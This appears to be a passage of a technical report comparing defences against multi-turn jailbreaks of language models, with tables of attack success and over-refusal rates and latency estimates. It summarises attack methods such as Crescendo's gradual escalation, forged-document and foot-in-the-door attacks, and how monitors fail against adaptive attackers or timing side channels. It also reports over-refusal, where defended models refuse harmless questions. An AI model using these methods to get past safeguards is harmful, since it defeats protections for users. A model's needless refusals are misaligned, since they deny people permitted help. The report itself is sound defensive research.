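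Every defence should face the same number of attempts. The turn budget in the survey by Li and colleagues limits the length of each conversation but not the number the attacker may start. X-Teaming succeeded against the Llama-3-8B model on 70.7% of goals with ten attack plans per goal, and on 97.6% with 40. An unequal budget can even make a defence look harmful. Rahman and colleagues' results table lists the 93.7% beside an ASR of 80.5% for a Llama with no attack conversations in its training, but the 93.7% comes from an attack with 50 plans per goal, and the 80.5% apparently from the standard ten.

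TRACE's robustness also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. When Miah and colleagues tried AutoDAN-Turbo, a strong single-message attack, on the Llama version, it succeeded on 11.7% of goals within three attempts, 21.7% within five and 38.3% within ten. Most of the multi-turn attacks below allowed only about three attempts, and a persistent user could make many more.

Finally, the over-refusal test has to use the same version of the model as the attacks, because a version that resists attacks well may also refuse many harmless requests. The TRACE variant with the simpler, harm-only reward cut X-Teaming's success rate to 0.8% and that of another attack, Chain-of-Attacks, to 3.3%. But it refused 36.7% of the prompts in PHTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, whereas the full version refused 7.0%.

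### Seven attacks on 120 goals

An attack counted as successful if any of its attempts at a goal worked. The language model Qwen3-32B wrote most of the attackers' messages, and GPT-4o planned some of the attacks in advance. The attacks were:

| Attack | Method | Attempts per goal | In TRACE's training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-Teaming | Follows a plan with a persona, a pretext and a final harmful request | 3 conversations of up to 7 turns | Yes |
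| Crescendo | Builds each message on the model's last reply | 3 conversations of up to 10 turns | Yes |
| ActorAttack | Asks about people and things connected with the harmful target | Up to 3 conversations | Yes |
| Chain-of-Attacks | Searches through chains of harmless-looking requests, backing up after failures | 3 searches of up to 10 steps | Yes |
| ICON | Hides the request in a forged document | Up to 6 attempts | Yes |
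| FITD (foot-in-the-door) | Sends seven gradually worsening prompts, then the harmful one | Up to 3 attempts | No |
| AMA | Sets up an analogy over three turns, then switches to the harmful target | Up to 9 attempts | No |

Two of the rival defences, X-Guard and Red-Queen-Guard, are refusal training as this report defines it. For X-Guard, Rahman and colleagues generated attacks with X-Teaming and replaced the harmful replies in successful ones with refusals. Miah and colleagues rebuilt X-Guard by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 20,000 of these conversations and 10,000 general ones. For Red-Queen-Guard, they trained the same model on 11,200 pairs of better and worse replies to Red Queen attacks.

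STAIR also trains the model to reason before it answers, but its 50,000 training examples are all single-turn. Self-Reminder here is only a prompt that tells the model to consider what the user is trying to achieve across all turns, but doesn't require it to write this down.

The table shows ASRs in per cent. The last row is the share of harmless prompts that the model answered in full, averaged over PHTest and XSTest.

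| Attack | No added defence | Self-Reminder | X-Guard | Red-Queen-Guard | STAIR | TRACE after SFT | TRACE after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-Teaming | 90.8 | 71.7 | 58.3 | 30.8 | 44.2 | 38.3 | 20.8 |
| Crescendo | 74.2 | 25.8 | 28.3 | 20.8 | 10.0 | 40.8 | 14.2 |
| ActorAttack | 45.0 | 11.7 | 19.2 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 18.3 | 4.2 |
| Chain-of-Attacks | 98.3 | 70.8 | 79.2 | 45.8 | 42.5 | 39.2 | 21.7 |
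| ICON | 86.7 | 61.7 | 65.0 | 80.0 | 69.2 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| FITD | 80.8 | 40.8 | 37.5 | 47.5 | 24.2 | 35.0 | 20.0 |
| AMA | 48.3 | 25.2 | 23.3 | 28.3 | 20.0 | 29.2 | 19.2 |
| Average of the seven | 74.9 | 44.0 | 44.4 | 37.5 | 31.4 | 29.0 | 14.5 |
| Harmless prompts answered | 93.0 | 61.1 | 87.5 | 78.8 | 53.1 | 90.1 | 93.3 |

ASRs are comparable only within a row, because each attack had its own budget and judge. Miah and colleagues also tried two guard-type filters, which did worse on average than any defence in the table.

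The final TRACE model's average attack success rate is less than half of STAIR's and about a third of X-Guard's. Unlike the other defended models, it answers as many harmless prompts as the undefended model. On five tests of general ability, it scores within two points of the original model or above it.

After SFT alone, TRACE has a better average than STAIR and Red-Queen-Guard only because of ICON. Without that attack, its average is 33.5%, worse than Red-Queen-Guard's 30.4% and STAIR's 25.2%. ICON's forged documents are distinctive, and TRACE's training included examples of them, unlike that of the other defences in the table. After RL, TRACE would have the best average even without ICON, at 16.7%.

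Miah and colleagues also calculated how much more effort an attacker needs per successful jailbreak than against the undefended model. For ICON, this was 82.9 times as much after SFT and 121.9 times as much after RL. These multipliers are based on only three successful goals after SFT and two after RL, so one more or one fewer success would change them substantially.

### The two attacks that TRACE had not seen

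FITD and AMA succeeded against the finished TRACE model in 47 of 240 cases, counting each goal once per attack, compared with 73 for X-Guard and 91 for Red-Queen-Guard. This is reasonable evidence that TRACE resists unfamiliar attacks better than those two versions of refusal training do. After SFT alone, though, the attacks succeeded against TRACE in 77 cases, slightly more than against X-Guard.

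STAIR lost 53, close to TRACE's 47. But against the five attacks in TRACE's training data, STAIR lost 211 of 600 and TRACE lost 75. TRACE's lead in robustness therefore comes almost entirely from the kinds of attack it was trained on. Its lead in helpfulness doesn't have this weakness, because the harmless test prompts come from sets that weren't in its training data.

Even FITD and AMA were somewhat familiar to TRACE. Qwen3-32B, the main attacker in the tests, had also written many of the attack conversations that TRACE trained on, some of them against the same Llama model. TRACE may have learned some of Qwen's phrasing habits. X-Guard and Red-Queen-Guard learned from attacks that other models wrote, so they lacked this possible advantage. A test with a different attacking model, or with people as attackers, would show whether it matters.

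The attackers adapted to TRACE's replies, but none of them used knowledge of its 11 cues or tried to manipulate its analysis. Miah and colleagues say TRACE may be vulnerable to both kinds of attack.

### Over-refusal

STAIR's results show why robustness should be judged alongside how a model handles harmless prompts. STAIR was not trained on multi-turn attacks, yet its average ASR was lower than that of both models given refusal training on such attacks. This could mean that reasoning carries over from single prompts to conversations. But STAIR fully answered only 44.1% of PHTest's harmless prompts and 62.0% of XSTest's. For example, it refused a question about where to "score" free sushi. *STAIR* (2025) describes training data that cover both safety and helpfulness, so including helpful examples doesn't by itself prevent over-refusal.

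TRACE answered 93.0% of PHTest and 93.6% of XSTest, which supports the claim that its caution doesn't depend on alarming words alone. But both sets contain only single messages, and the risk with a method like TRACE is that the model starts treating harmless conversations as suspicious as they get longer. A model that answered everything through the fourth turn and then refused every sensitive question would get full marks on both sets. The near absence of cues in ordinary conversations is some reassurance, but those conversations were on non-sensitive topics. None of these tests includes a user like the runner who asks four questions about her own account.

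### The same recipe on Qwen3-8B

Miah and colleagues repeated the training on Qwen3-8B with the same data and rewards. The average ASR over the seven attacks fell from 77.0% to 13.8%, almost the same as the Llama result. For Crescendo, it fell from 89.2% to 14.2%, and for the two held-out attacks it fell to 15.0% and 19.2%.

They take this as confirmation that the protection comes from reasoning over the conversation and not from some feature of the original model. Ruling out a feature of the original model is fair, but the replication copied the whole recipe, including the attack conversations and the RL scorer, so it can't show which part was responsible. They also didn't train the rival defences on Qwen3-8B or report over-refusal scores for it, so that model may have become more cautious in general.

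### A closer look at Crescendo

Crescendo is the attack closest to the definition of gradual escalation, and TRACE's SFT stage did worst on it. It succeeded on 49 of the 120 goals against TRACE after SFT, compared with 34 against X-Guard, 31 against the Self-Reminder prompt and 25 against Red-Queen-Guard. TRACE's training data included Crescendo conversations, unlike that of X-Guard and Red-Queen-Guard.

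Chance might explain the 15-goal gap with X-Guard, though not easily, since two equally good defences would differ by that much or more about one time in 20. They would differ by 24 goals or more, the gap with Red-Queen-Guard, about once in a thousand times. At least one form of refusal training was therefore better against Crescendo than a model that had learned, by imitation alone, to write an analysis of the whole conversation.

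*YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) reports a similar result for a guard model trained by SFT to explain a safety judgement and then give its verdict. The explanations didn't reliably support correct verdicts and could distract from them. On one set of multilingual prompts, RL with a reward for the correct verdict raised the explain-first score from 74.19 to 79.34, above the SFT model's score when it gave its verdict directly.

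Something like this may have happened to TRACE. A model that has learned to write plausible harmless readings of a request may use one to justify helping, and SFT barely penalises it for getting the final decision wrong. Most early turns in the training data are also labelled ALLOW, and Shen and colleagues' guard missed most attacks when they trained it on unweighted labels for each turn. Miah and colleagues don't break down the SFT model's Crescendo failures, so these are only possible explanations.

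After RL, Crescendo succeeded on 17 of the 120 goals, down from 49. STAIR had the lowest count, 12, but the difference between 17 and 12 could easily be due to chance. If both defences had the same true failure rate of about 12%, two separate tests of 120 goals would differ by at least five goals more than a third of the time.

This calculation treats the tests as separate, but both defences faced the same goals, and some goals are harder to defend than others. In the most favourable case for STAIR, TRACE failed on all 12 goals that STAIR failed on, plus five more. Only those five goals would then be evidence that STAIR is better. If the two defences were equally good, each would be equally likely to be the one that succeeded on any of the five, and the same defence would succeed on all five one time in 16. Even in this case, it would be rash to call STAIR better. Miah and colleagues could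 show which case applies by publishing the results for each goal.

The attacker's messages also vary by chance from run to run, so repeating the test with the same models and goals would give somewhat different counts. Running the whole test a few times would measure this variation better than any calculation from one run.

STAIR often refuses sensitive but acceptable questions, which also complicates the comparison. Crescendo starts with such a question, so STAIR may stop some attacks early. The pattern was roughly similar for AltTrain and its rival STAR-1, where Crescendo succeeded less often against the models that refused more harmless prompts. TRACE could probably match STAIR's score by being more cautious, as its variant with the simpler reward did against two other attacks, but Miah and colleagues don't report that variant's Crescendo score.

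### What the comparison isolates

The defences in the table differ in much more than whether they write out their reasoning. X-Guard was trained with SFT on one kind of attack, and Red-Queen-Guard was trained on preference pairs based on another. TRACE was trained on five kinds of attack and then with RL, and its system prompt contains a long rubric.

Any of these could account for a large part of its lead. The variant with the simpler reward still wrote the full analysis at every turn. Changing only its reward and the mix of training data moved X-Teaming's success rate from 20.8% to 0.8%, a bigger change than the gap between X-Guard and STAIR on that attack.

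Miah and colleagues stress that TRACE needed only 4,900 training conversations, against X-Guard's 30,000. The smaller dataset may not be much of a handicap. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, trained models to summarise their intended answer and check the summary against safety policies before replying. In their experiments on single prompts, 500 examples worked about as well as 80,000. If that holds for conversations, the variety of attacks and the quality of the labels probably matter more than the number of examples.

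The paper's appendices describe how the researchers built each rival defence and what happened when they changed the reward, but the paper reports no model trained on the same data without the analysis traces.

### The missing experiment

The experiment would train two groups of models, both starting from Llama-3.1-8B. They would use the same 12,500 SFT examples with the same answers, including refusals wherever the label is DECLINE. One group would learn to write the analysis and the answer, and the other only the answer. Both would keep the rubric in the system prompt, but the second group's prompt would leave out the request for an analysis.

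Both groups would then be trained with RL on the same 5,700 examples. The rewards for cues and risk scores can't apply to a model that writes neither, so the cleanest design would reward only the answer in both groups. Another version with TRACE's full reward would show what the extra rewards add. Testing each model before and after RL would separate the effect of the analysis from the effect of RL, which the current comparison can't do.

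A third group of models could test whether the reasoning has to be cumulative. They would write an analysis of the same length and format, but only of the latest message. If they resisted attacks just as well, the benefit would come from judging the request before answering, as AltTrain's models do, rather than from connecting the messages.

The test would need more than 120 goals, because detecting a drop in attack success rate from 20% to 10% with 80% power takes about 200 goals per model, and smaller differences need many more. Pooling several attacks or repeating the runs would help. The over-refusal test would need harmless conversations that escalate, as well as single prompts.

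OpenAI has run a similarly controlled comparison on a different question. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compares two versions of a reasoning model with the same architecture, pretraining data and amount of safety training. One learned by refusal training and the other by "safe-completion" training, which rewards the most helpful answer that stays safe. OpenAI also compared two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, but noted that these differ in many other ways, so only the matched pair can show the effect of the training method.

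Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) came closest to running the missing experiment in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*. They trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a very small model, on the same prompts in several ways. One version learned by SFT to reproduce reasoning traces and answers, one by RL with reasoning, and one by RL without any traces at either stage. Both RL versions used the same reward, which scored answers to harmful prompts for safety and answers to harmless ones for helpfulness. For each method, they trained five models with between 10% and 90% harmful prompts. This let them compare methods at similar levels of over-refusal, which isn't possible when comparing TRACE with STAIR.

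RL with reasoning did best, refusing the fewest harmless prompts at a given level of safety. RL without reasoning did better than SFT with reasoning, but not against every attack. SFT with reasoning was safer against GCG, which uses the model's internals to find a string of characters that provokes compliance. RL without reasoning was safer against PAIR, which is more like Crescendo because its attacker uses ordinary language and adapts to the replies.

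This matches TRACE's results quite well, since SFT with traces was unimpressive and RL brought most of the improvement. It suggests that a TRACE model trained with the same RL but without traces would get much of the way to 14.5%, and that the traces would still add something. Kim and colleagues tested only single-turn attacks, though, so we can only guess how much the traces would add under gradual escalation.

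Other work on single prompts also gives qualified support for training models to reason. Models trained with Intent-FT resisted PAIR far better than models given ordinary refusal training, but the two groups were trained on different prompts. The method in *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* generalises better than training on refusals alone, but still does worse than the best safety training on some unfamiliar attacks.

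### How much of the conversation an attack needs

The case for analysing the whole conversation depends on the early messages mattering. Wei, Lee and Erichson tested this in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (October 2026). They took successful multi-turn attacks, deleted the earliest user messages, and sent the rest unchanged in a new conversation, where the model wrote new replies. They looked for the shortest run of final messages that reached the same harm score as the original attack.

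They divided the length of that run by the number of user messages in the full attack. A ratio of 1 means the attack needed every message. For attacks of three or more turns, the ratio averaged about 0.5 to 0.6. Among 111 successful five-turn X-Teaming attacks, it averaged 0.51, so two or three of the five messages were usually enough. For two-turn attacks, the averages of 0.73 and 0.68 imply that the last message alone was enough in 54% and 64% of cases.

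This weakens the evidence that TRACE's success depends on cumulative reasoning. If the last two or three messages are enough for an attack to succeed, a defence that uses only those messages may have enough information to stop it. In the invented conversation about the runner, the third and fourth messages would worry most readers even without the two opening questions about fitness apps.

Even with half the messages deleted on average, most longer attacks still contain more than one, so the conversation still matters. A defence that judged only the latest message would miss the connection between them. Wei and colleagues point out that the deleted messages may also have helped the attacker work out what to ask later. Their attacks came from X-Teaming, whose plans end in an explicit request, and from a trained attacker called TROJail. Crescendo may behave differently, since the last request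 seldom worked without the opening one in Russinovich and colleagues' small profanity test.

The method may also underestimate how much history is needed. Wei and colleagues replayed runs of different lengths and kept the shortest one that worked. Since the model's replies vary, a short run could succeed by luck. They say repeating each replay would give more robust estimates.

Reading more history can hurt a detector. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) tested one that scores the user's messages by how strongly they activate a model's safety-related gradients, the signals used to adjust a model in training. It measured AUC, the chance that the detector scores a random attack above a random ordinary conversation, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For successful Crescendo attacks, AUC was 0.50 with only the latest message and well below 0.5 with three, seven or all of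 the messages, because the harmless early messages diluted what little signal there was. Giving a defence the whole conversation therefore doesn't guarantee that it will use it well, though TRACE needn't have the same problem. This detector ignored the model's own replies, where much of Crescendo's harmful material appears, and could not reason about how the messages fit together.

A simple check would be to run the trained TRACE model on the same attacks with the earliest messages hidden. If its ASR barely changed, most of the benefit would come from judging recent messages carefully.

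Wei and colleagues also trained versions of TurnGate, the guard model from Shen and colleagues. TurnGate normally learns whether to block a turn from the rewards of every later turn, and they limited how many later turns counted. At the guard's original blocking threshold, counting more later turns helped. But once they had chosen a suitable threshold for each version on separate data, a guard that learned only from the current turn did almost as well as one that learned from every later turn as well. This suggests that TRACE loses little by scoring each turn separately. Every version of the guard could still read the whole conversation.

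### OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT

The defences that Miah and colleagues compared all protect a small open model with 8 billion parameters. The most direct claim of this kind about a widely used product is in OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026). With advice from psychiatrists and psychologists, OpenAI updated its policies and training so that ChatGPT would notice warning signs that build up over a conversation about suicide, self-harm or harming others.

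The company says that in tests with long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. It also tested cases where the warning signs appeared in an earlier conversation. On GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

For those cases, OpenAI uses what it calls safety summaries. A model trained for safety reasoning writes short factual notes about earlier conversations that could matter in a rare, high-risk situation. ChatGPT keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious concern. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies with and without the summaries.

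OpenAI reports a 50% improvement but not the rates before or after the update. A relative gain of 50% could mean that ChatGPT went from giving the intended response in 20% of the test conversations to 30%, or from 60% to 90%. Since no rate can exceed 100%, ChatGPT must have started at two-thirds or lower, or at half or lower if OpenAI meant percentage points. Either way, before the update it failed to give the intended response in at least a third of these self-harm tests. OpenAI chose difficult cases, so this isn't the failure rate in ordinary use.

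The figures also combine the effects of new policies, new training and, in the tests across conversations, the summaries. OpenAI didn't compare the update with an equal amount of refusal training. The people in these conversations are in distress or may be dangerous, but they aren't rewriting their messages to defeat a safeguard, so the results have little bearing on Crescendo. The check for side effects covered everyday chats, not harmless conversations about suicide or violence, where over-refusal is most likely. The model could therefore have become less helpful to a bereaved relative or a crime novelist without any change in the published numbers.

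Safety summaries address a gap in TRACE, which reads only one conversation at a time. OpenAI limits the summaries to self-harm and harm to others for now, though it may extend the approach to areas such as biology and cybersecurity. A question about how fitness apps share routes probably wouldn't lead to a summary, since on its own it gives no sign of danger.

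## Measuring and reducing the delay

A model that writes an analysis before each answer makes every user wait, though most would never attack the model. The wait depends on how much text the model has to read and write before the first word the user can see.

### Where the delay comes from

TRACE delays the answer in three ways. The model writes its analysis first. Its system prompt contains the whole rubric (about 2,000 words, or roughly 2,700 tokens). The model also receives the entire conversation so far at every turn.

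Models read much faster than they write. A model can process the tokens of a prompt side by side, but it has to write one token at a time because each depends on the ones before it. The wait for the first visible word is roughly

delay = (tokens to read / reading speed) + (trace tokens / writing speed)

Network delays and queues for hardware come on top, but users would face those without a trace too.

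Caching avoids most of the work of processing the prompt. A model computes internal values for each token that depend only on that token and the ones before it. A server can store these values and, if the next request begins with the same text, process only what is new. TRACE's rubric is identical in every conversation, so one stored copy can serve every user. The server can also reuse the values for most of the conversation so far, except the model's last answer. TRACE drops earlier analyses from the history, but the server computed the values for that answer with an analysis in front of it, so it has to process the answer again.

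Suppose each prompt starts with 2,700 tokens of fixed text, each user message has 50 tokens, each answer has 350, and the server reads 5,000 tokens per second. At the 20th turn, the full prompt has 10,350 tokens and takes 2.1 seconds to read. With caching, the server reads only the last answer and the new message, which total 400 tokens and take under a tenth of a second. Over all 20 turns, caching cuts the reading from 131,000 tokens to 10,350, or from 26 seconds to two. Reading speeds vary a lot with the model and the hardware, but writing the reasoning trace takes most of the time in any setup with a working cache.

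### TRACE's traces in seconds

Miah and colleagues counted the reasoning tokens that TRACE and STAIR wrote per turn but didn't time either model, so the times in this table are calculated at an assumed 100 tokens per second. The 95th percentile is the length that one turn in 20 exceeded.

| Setting | TRACE, mean tokens | TRACE, 95th percentile | TRACE, mean seconds | STAIR, mean tokens | STAIR, 95th percentile | STAIR, mean seconds |
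|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations | 251 | 320 | 2.5 | 594 | 1,230 | 5.9 |
| Sensitive prompts (PHTest) | 348 | 475 | 3.5 | 499 | 1,139 | 5.0 |
| Multi-turn attacks | 521 | 788 | 5.2 | 660 | 1,249 | 6.6 |

In an ordinary 20-turn chat, TRACE would generate about 5,000 hidden tokens, a total wait of 50 seconds for the user. STAIR would generate about 11,900, a wait of two minutes. At 50 tokens per second, both waits would double. The middle row covers 3,269 prompts, but the over-refusal test used only the 2,077 that PHTest classes as harmless, so the row probably includes some borderline requests.

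The comparison slightly favors TRACE, because STAIR's reasoning includes part of the work of answering, while TRACE's contains only the safety analysis. STAIR's reasoning therefore grows when the model has something to explain. Under attack, STAIR averaged 825 tokens on turns it answered and 224 on turns it refused. TRACE showed the opposite pattern, with 403 tokens for ALLOW, 640 for CAUTION and 687 for DECLINE. If a hard question also needed working out, that reasoning would add to TRACE's total.

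TRACE's longer traces under attack, which Miah and colleagues present as a sensible use of tokens, have little effect on the total number of tokens. If one turn in 1,000 belonged to an attack, attacks would account for about 0.2% of all trace tokens, and at one turn in 100, they would account for 2%. Almost any saving has to come from the 251 tokens that TRACE writes when nothing is wrong.

The uneven trace lengths could also help an attacker. Under attack, a CAUTION trace was on average 237 tokens longer than an ALLOW trace, which adds more than two seconds at 100 tokens per second. Someone timing the replies might detect a CAUTION trace before the model refused anything. Miah and colleagues didn't test this. A provider could hide the difference by releasing every answer after the same total time, but that would slow down everyone else.

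### Shorter traces

TRACE writes its full analysis even on a harmless turn, including explanations for both readings of the user's intent. By contrast, AltTrain's 69 tokens would take 0.7 seconds at the same speed.

Some classifiers generate almost no text. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters Anthropic developed to screen the inputs and outputs of its Claude models. The input filter generates one token. The output filter generates none, because a small added component turns the model's internal values directly into a score. Versions that generated written reasoning before their verdict added a variable number of output tokens, which made their compute use harder to predict.

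TRACE could probably use a short form too. On a turn with no cues and a risk score of 1, the model might write only those two facts and the action, in about 30 tokens, which would cut the wait over a 20-turn chat from 50 seconds to six. Miah and colleagues didn't try this. But the model could choose the short form only by deciding at the start that the conversation is harmless, and they added the two readings to prevent such early commitment. A developer would have to retrain the model on shortened examples and check whether it started to miss attacks in their middle turns.

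### Analysis only when a cheap check raises doubt

A model could also skip the analysis on most turns. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea at Google DeepMind on requests for help with cyberattacks. The first check is a *probe*, a small classifier that uses the internal values the main model has already computed while reading the prompt, so it adds almost no time. The system passes requests with very low probe scores and flags those with very high ones. A language model with written instructions decides the rest.

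When the probe passed 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower error rate than Flash judging every case, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars were wide and mostly overlapped, so the safer conclusion is that the two were about equally accurate. The error rate weights false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, which suits a filter that mostly handles harmless requests.

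If TRACE wrote its analysis on only the more sensitive 8% of harmless turns, at 348 tokens each, the average would fall to 28 tokens per turn and the wait over a 20-turn chat to under six seconds. This would save as much as the short form, and the uncertain cases would still get the full analysis.

However, the selected probe is weakest against attacks like Crescendo. It missed 26% of artificial conversations that escalate from harmless questions to malicious ones, while Flash missed 13.5%. The probe raised fewer false alarms on harmless conversations about cybersecurity, 11.5% against 19.7% for Flash. If the probe confidently passes an attack, Flash never receives it, so the combination will keep some of the probe's misses. The combined error rate pools nine test sets, so we can't tell from it how many of these misses remain. Kramár and colleagues also write that their techniques don't greatly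 reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

Companies already use this arrangement. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a version of Anthropic's filters that judges the model's output together with the surrounding conversation, and runs its more compute-intensive classifier only on content that a lighter one has flagged. According to *Exstill* (2026), which includes an overview of how large companies screen traffic, the first filters increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%, and the newer ones increase it by roughly 1%. Over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newer system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. The computing figures don't measure how long a user waits.

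The same overview describes OpenAI's Safety Reasoner, a model that reasons about safety policy. Smaller classifiers decide what it should assess, and OpenAI sometimes runs it alongside the conversation so that it doesn't delay the answer. A verdict that arrives after an answer can't undo it, but such a verdict is more useful against gradual escalation than against a single harmful request. If the verdict on the third message arrives while the user is typing the fourth, the system can still refuse the fourth.

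### A running summary in place of the full history

A defence can also avoid rereading the whole conversation by keeping a compact record and updating it at each turn. In *DeepContext*, Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026) built a detector that works this way for the company Highflame. At each turn, a small text model turns the user's latest message into a list of numbers. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from one turn to the next, combines those numbers with that memory. A final classifier uses both the memory and the latest message, so one openly harmful message can still trigger it.

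DeepContext took 19 milliseconds per turn, against 43 to 125 for three open guard models that are language models. The paper's text gives 1,430 milliseconds for the slowest of the three, more than ten times the figure in its table, so the size of the advantage is unclear. It wouldn't matter much to a user of TRACE either way, since even 125 milliseconds is only as long as TRACE would need to write about 12 tokens.

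The stronger argument for a running record is accuracy. The researchers tested DeepContext and rival systems on 210 multi-turn jailbreaks and 800 harmless conversations. DeepContext had an F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct, of 0.84. The next best system scored 0.67. None of the language models did better with the full conversation than with only the last five turns. Llama Guard 4 scored 0.42 with the full conversation and 0.51 with the last five turns. The gradient-based detector similarly did worse when given more of a Crescendo conversation. DeepContext may have had an advantage because its training data included other examples from three of the test sources.

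Based on the published scores, DeepContext would have flagged about 28 of the 800 harmless conversations and missed about 36 of the 210 attacks. If it were used to trigger a fuller analysis, it would interrupt few harmless users, but about one attack in six would never reach that analysis. As Albrethsen and colleagues describe it, the network also receives only the user's messages, not the model's replies.

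*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) proposes tracking how far the topic has drifted, what the model has already disclosed, and whether its refusals have softened. These signals are closer to what users exploit when they escalate gradually. A written summary can hold the same information, as OpenAI's safety summaries do across conversations.

Evidence on written summaries within a conversation is limited. Shen and colleagues had a small model summarise each conversation and passed the summary to a guard model. Qwen Guard missed 81.5% of attacks when it read the summary, compared with 78.8% when it read the full conversation. Llama Guard missed at least 99% either way. Since neither guard could use the full conversation, the test doesn't show how much a summary would hurt the performance of a model that can. The instruction to the small model also specified only the "key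 intent and content", and didn't mention disclosures or softened refusals.

In the worked example, a server with caching spends under a tenth of a second per turn on the history, so a summary would save TRACE little time. It would help more with very long conversations, or on servers that soon delete their cached values. Writing the summary takes time, but the model can do it after answering, while the user reads.

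### Reasoning the model already does

Many current models already reason in writing before every answer. If the safety check is part of that reasoning, it might add a sentence or two instead of 251 tokens. Deliberative alignment puts the check there, and AltTrain adds one sentence of judgement to the reasoning trace.

A reasoning model doesn't necessarily make the check unless it is trained to. In *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues*, three multi-turn attacks succeeded on average 84.7% of the time against o4-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, and 83.3% against GPT-4.1, which doesn't. But in Cisco's tests, Grok 4.1 Fast was much safer with reasoning turned on, so the benefit seems to depend on what the developer trained the model to reason about.

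TRACE's replication on Qwen3-8B could have measured the saving, because that model has its own thinking mode. Miah and colleagues don't report token counts for the replication, so it's unclear whether the safety analysis replaced the model's usual reasoning or lengthened it.

### Giving the analysis to a separate reader

A developer can also leave the main model unchanged and have a second model read the conversation. In STREAM, the second model does this before the main model answers. In TurnGate, it checks the finished draft, and THRD uses several checks around the answer. The table shows their published results, which aren't comparable because the attacks, judges and protected models differ.

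| Defence | Reader | Attack success rate | Over-refusal | Time per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Trained model with 1.5 billion parameters | GPT-4.1, average of three attacks: 83.3% without it, 40.7% with it | Not measured | Not measured |
| TurnGate | Trained model with 4 billion parameters | 26% with the smallest attack budget, just under 68% with the largest | Blocked 16.6% of harmless conversations | "Negligible", but not measured |
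| THRD | Prompts, no training | X-Teaming on HarmBench goals: 100% to 4.0% on Qwen2.5-7B, 86.7% to 1.6% on Llama-3-8B | Refused 12.4% and 18.8% of XSTest's harmless prompts, against 9.6% and 16.0% without it | 15.2 and 22.2 seconds |

#### STREAM

The STREAM moderator in *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* was trained on 2,177 attack conversations. Annotators marked each turn for signs of an attack, with a category and a severity from 0 to 10, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then wrote reasoning explaining their labels. The annotators knew the attacker's goal from the start, which can cause hindsight bias that TRACE's labelling mostly avoids. The moderator adds its warnings to the user's message, and the main model determines how to respond to them.

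The warnings cut Crescendo's success rate on GPT-4.1 from 88% to 18%, but X-Teaming still succeeded 86% to 92% of the time on all three protected models. Training mattered more than the moderator's ability to reason, since the same small reasoning model without the training reduced average attack success on GPT-4.1 only to 79.3%.

There was no over-refusal test, so the closest substitute is a test of general ability. GPT-4.1's score on MMLU, which tests general knowledge, fell from 91.3% to 87.2%, a larger drop than any rival filter caused. The moderator may have added warnings to some harmless questions. The main model also cannot start until the moderator finishes reasoning. A model with 1.5 billion parameters writes much faster than a large one, so the wait could be shorter than TRACE's, depending on how much the moderator writes.

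#### TurnGate

TurnGate, the guard model from Shen and colleagues, classifies the draft answer by outputting a single token. Because it checks the draft, it can distinguish an answer that would complete a harmful plan from one that stays general, even when the user's question is the same.

The description "negligible" doesn't account for how this placement delays the first word. The main model has to finish its answer before TurnGate can judge it, so the user can't read the answer as the model writes it. With a 350-token answer at 100 tokens per second, the first word would appear after 3.5 seconds plus TurnGate's reading time, later than with TRACE on an average harmless turn. The whole answer would arrive sooner, though, at about 3.5 seconds instead of six. Which is better depends on whether users mind waiting for the first word more than waiting for the whole answer.

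TurnGate's results show that a trained monitor can do well without writing out its reasoning. Shen and colleagues compared it with an Intention Analysis monitor, which wrote out the user's goal and then classified it. TurnGate missed 17.7% of attacks and let 83.4% of harmless conversations through. The Intention Analysis monitor missed 62.3% and let 75.2% through, even though it ran on GPT-5.2, a far larger model. But TurnGate had been trained on this kind of attack and could read the draft answer, while the other monitor had neither advantage, so the comparison doesn't show whether writing out the reasoning helps.

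TurnGate's protection weakened when the subject changed or the attacker got more attempts. After training only on chemistry conversations, it missed 50.3% of cybersecurity attacks, compared with 20.8% after training on cybersecurity. In live tests, the attacker could go back and try another route after a block. Attack success rose from 26% with one round to just under 68% with five rounds, each allowing five attempts. Against Intention Analysis, attack success was about 77% with five rounds.

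#### THRD

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, avoid training altogether. One prompt gives the latest message a risk score R from 1 to 5. Another has a model read the whole history and judge whether it shows malicious intent. A third judges whether the model's answer could help with later harm, but only after the user has received the answer, and its verdict counts at the next turn. A formula combines the three:

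F = R + (1 − (R − 1)/4) × H

Here H rises if the previous turn's verdict on the history or on the answer was bad. The history counts fully when the latest message scores 1, half as much when it scores 3, and not at all when it scores 5, because a message scoring 5 is already bad enough to refuse. The model answers normally if F is at most 2, answers with safety constraints if F is above 2 but at most 3.5, and refuses if F is higher. The system also adds a penalty if the score hasn't fallen over three turns. As printed, this rule includes scores that stay level, so a long and entirely steady conversation would receive the penalty too.

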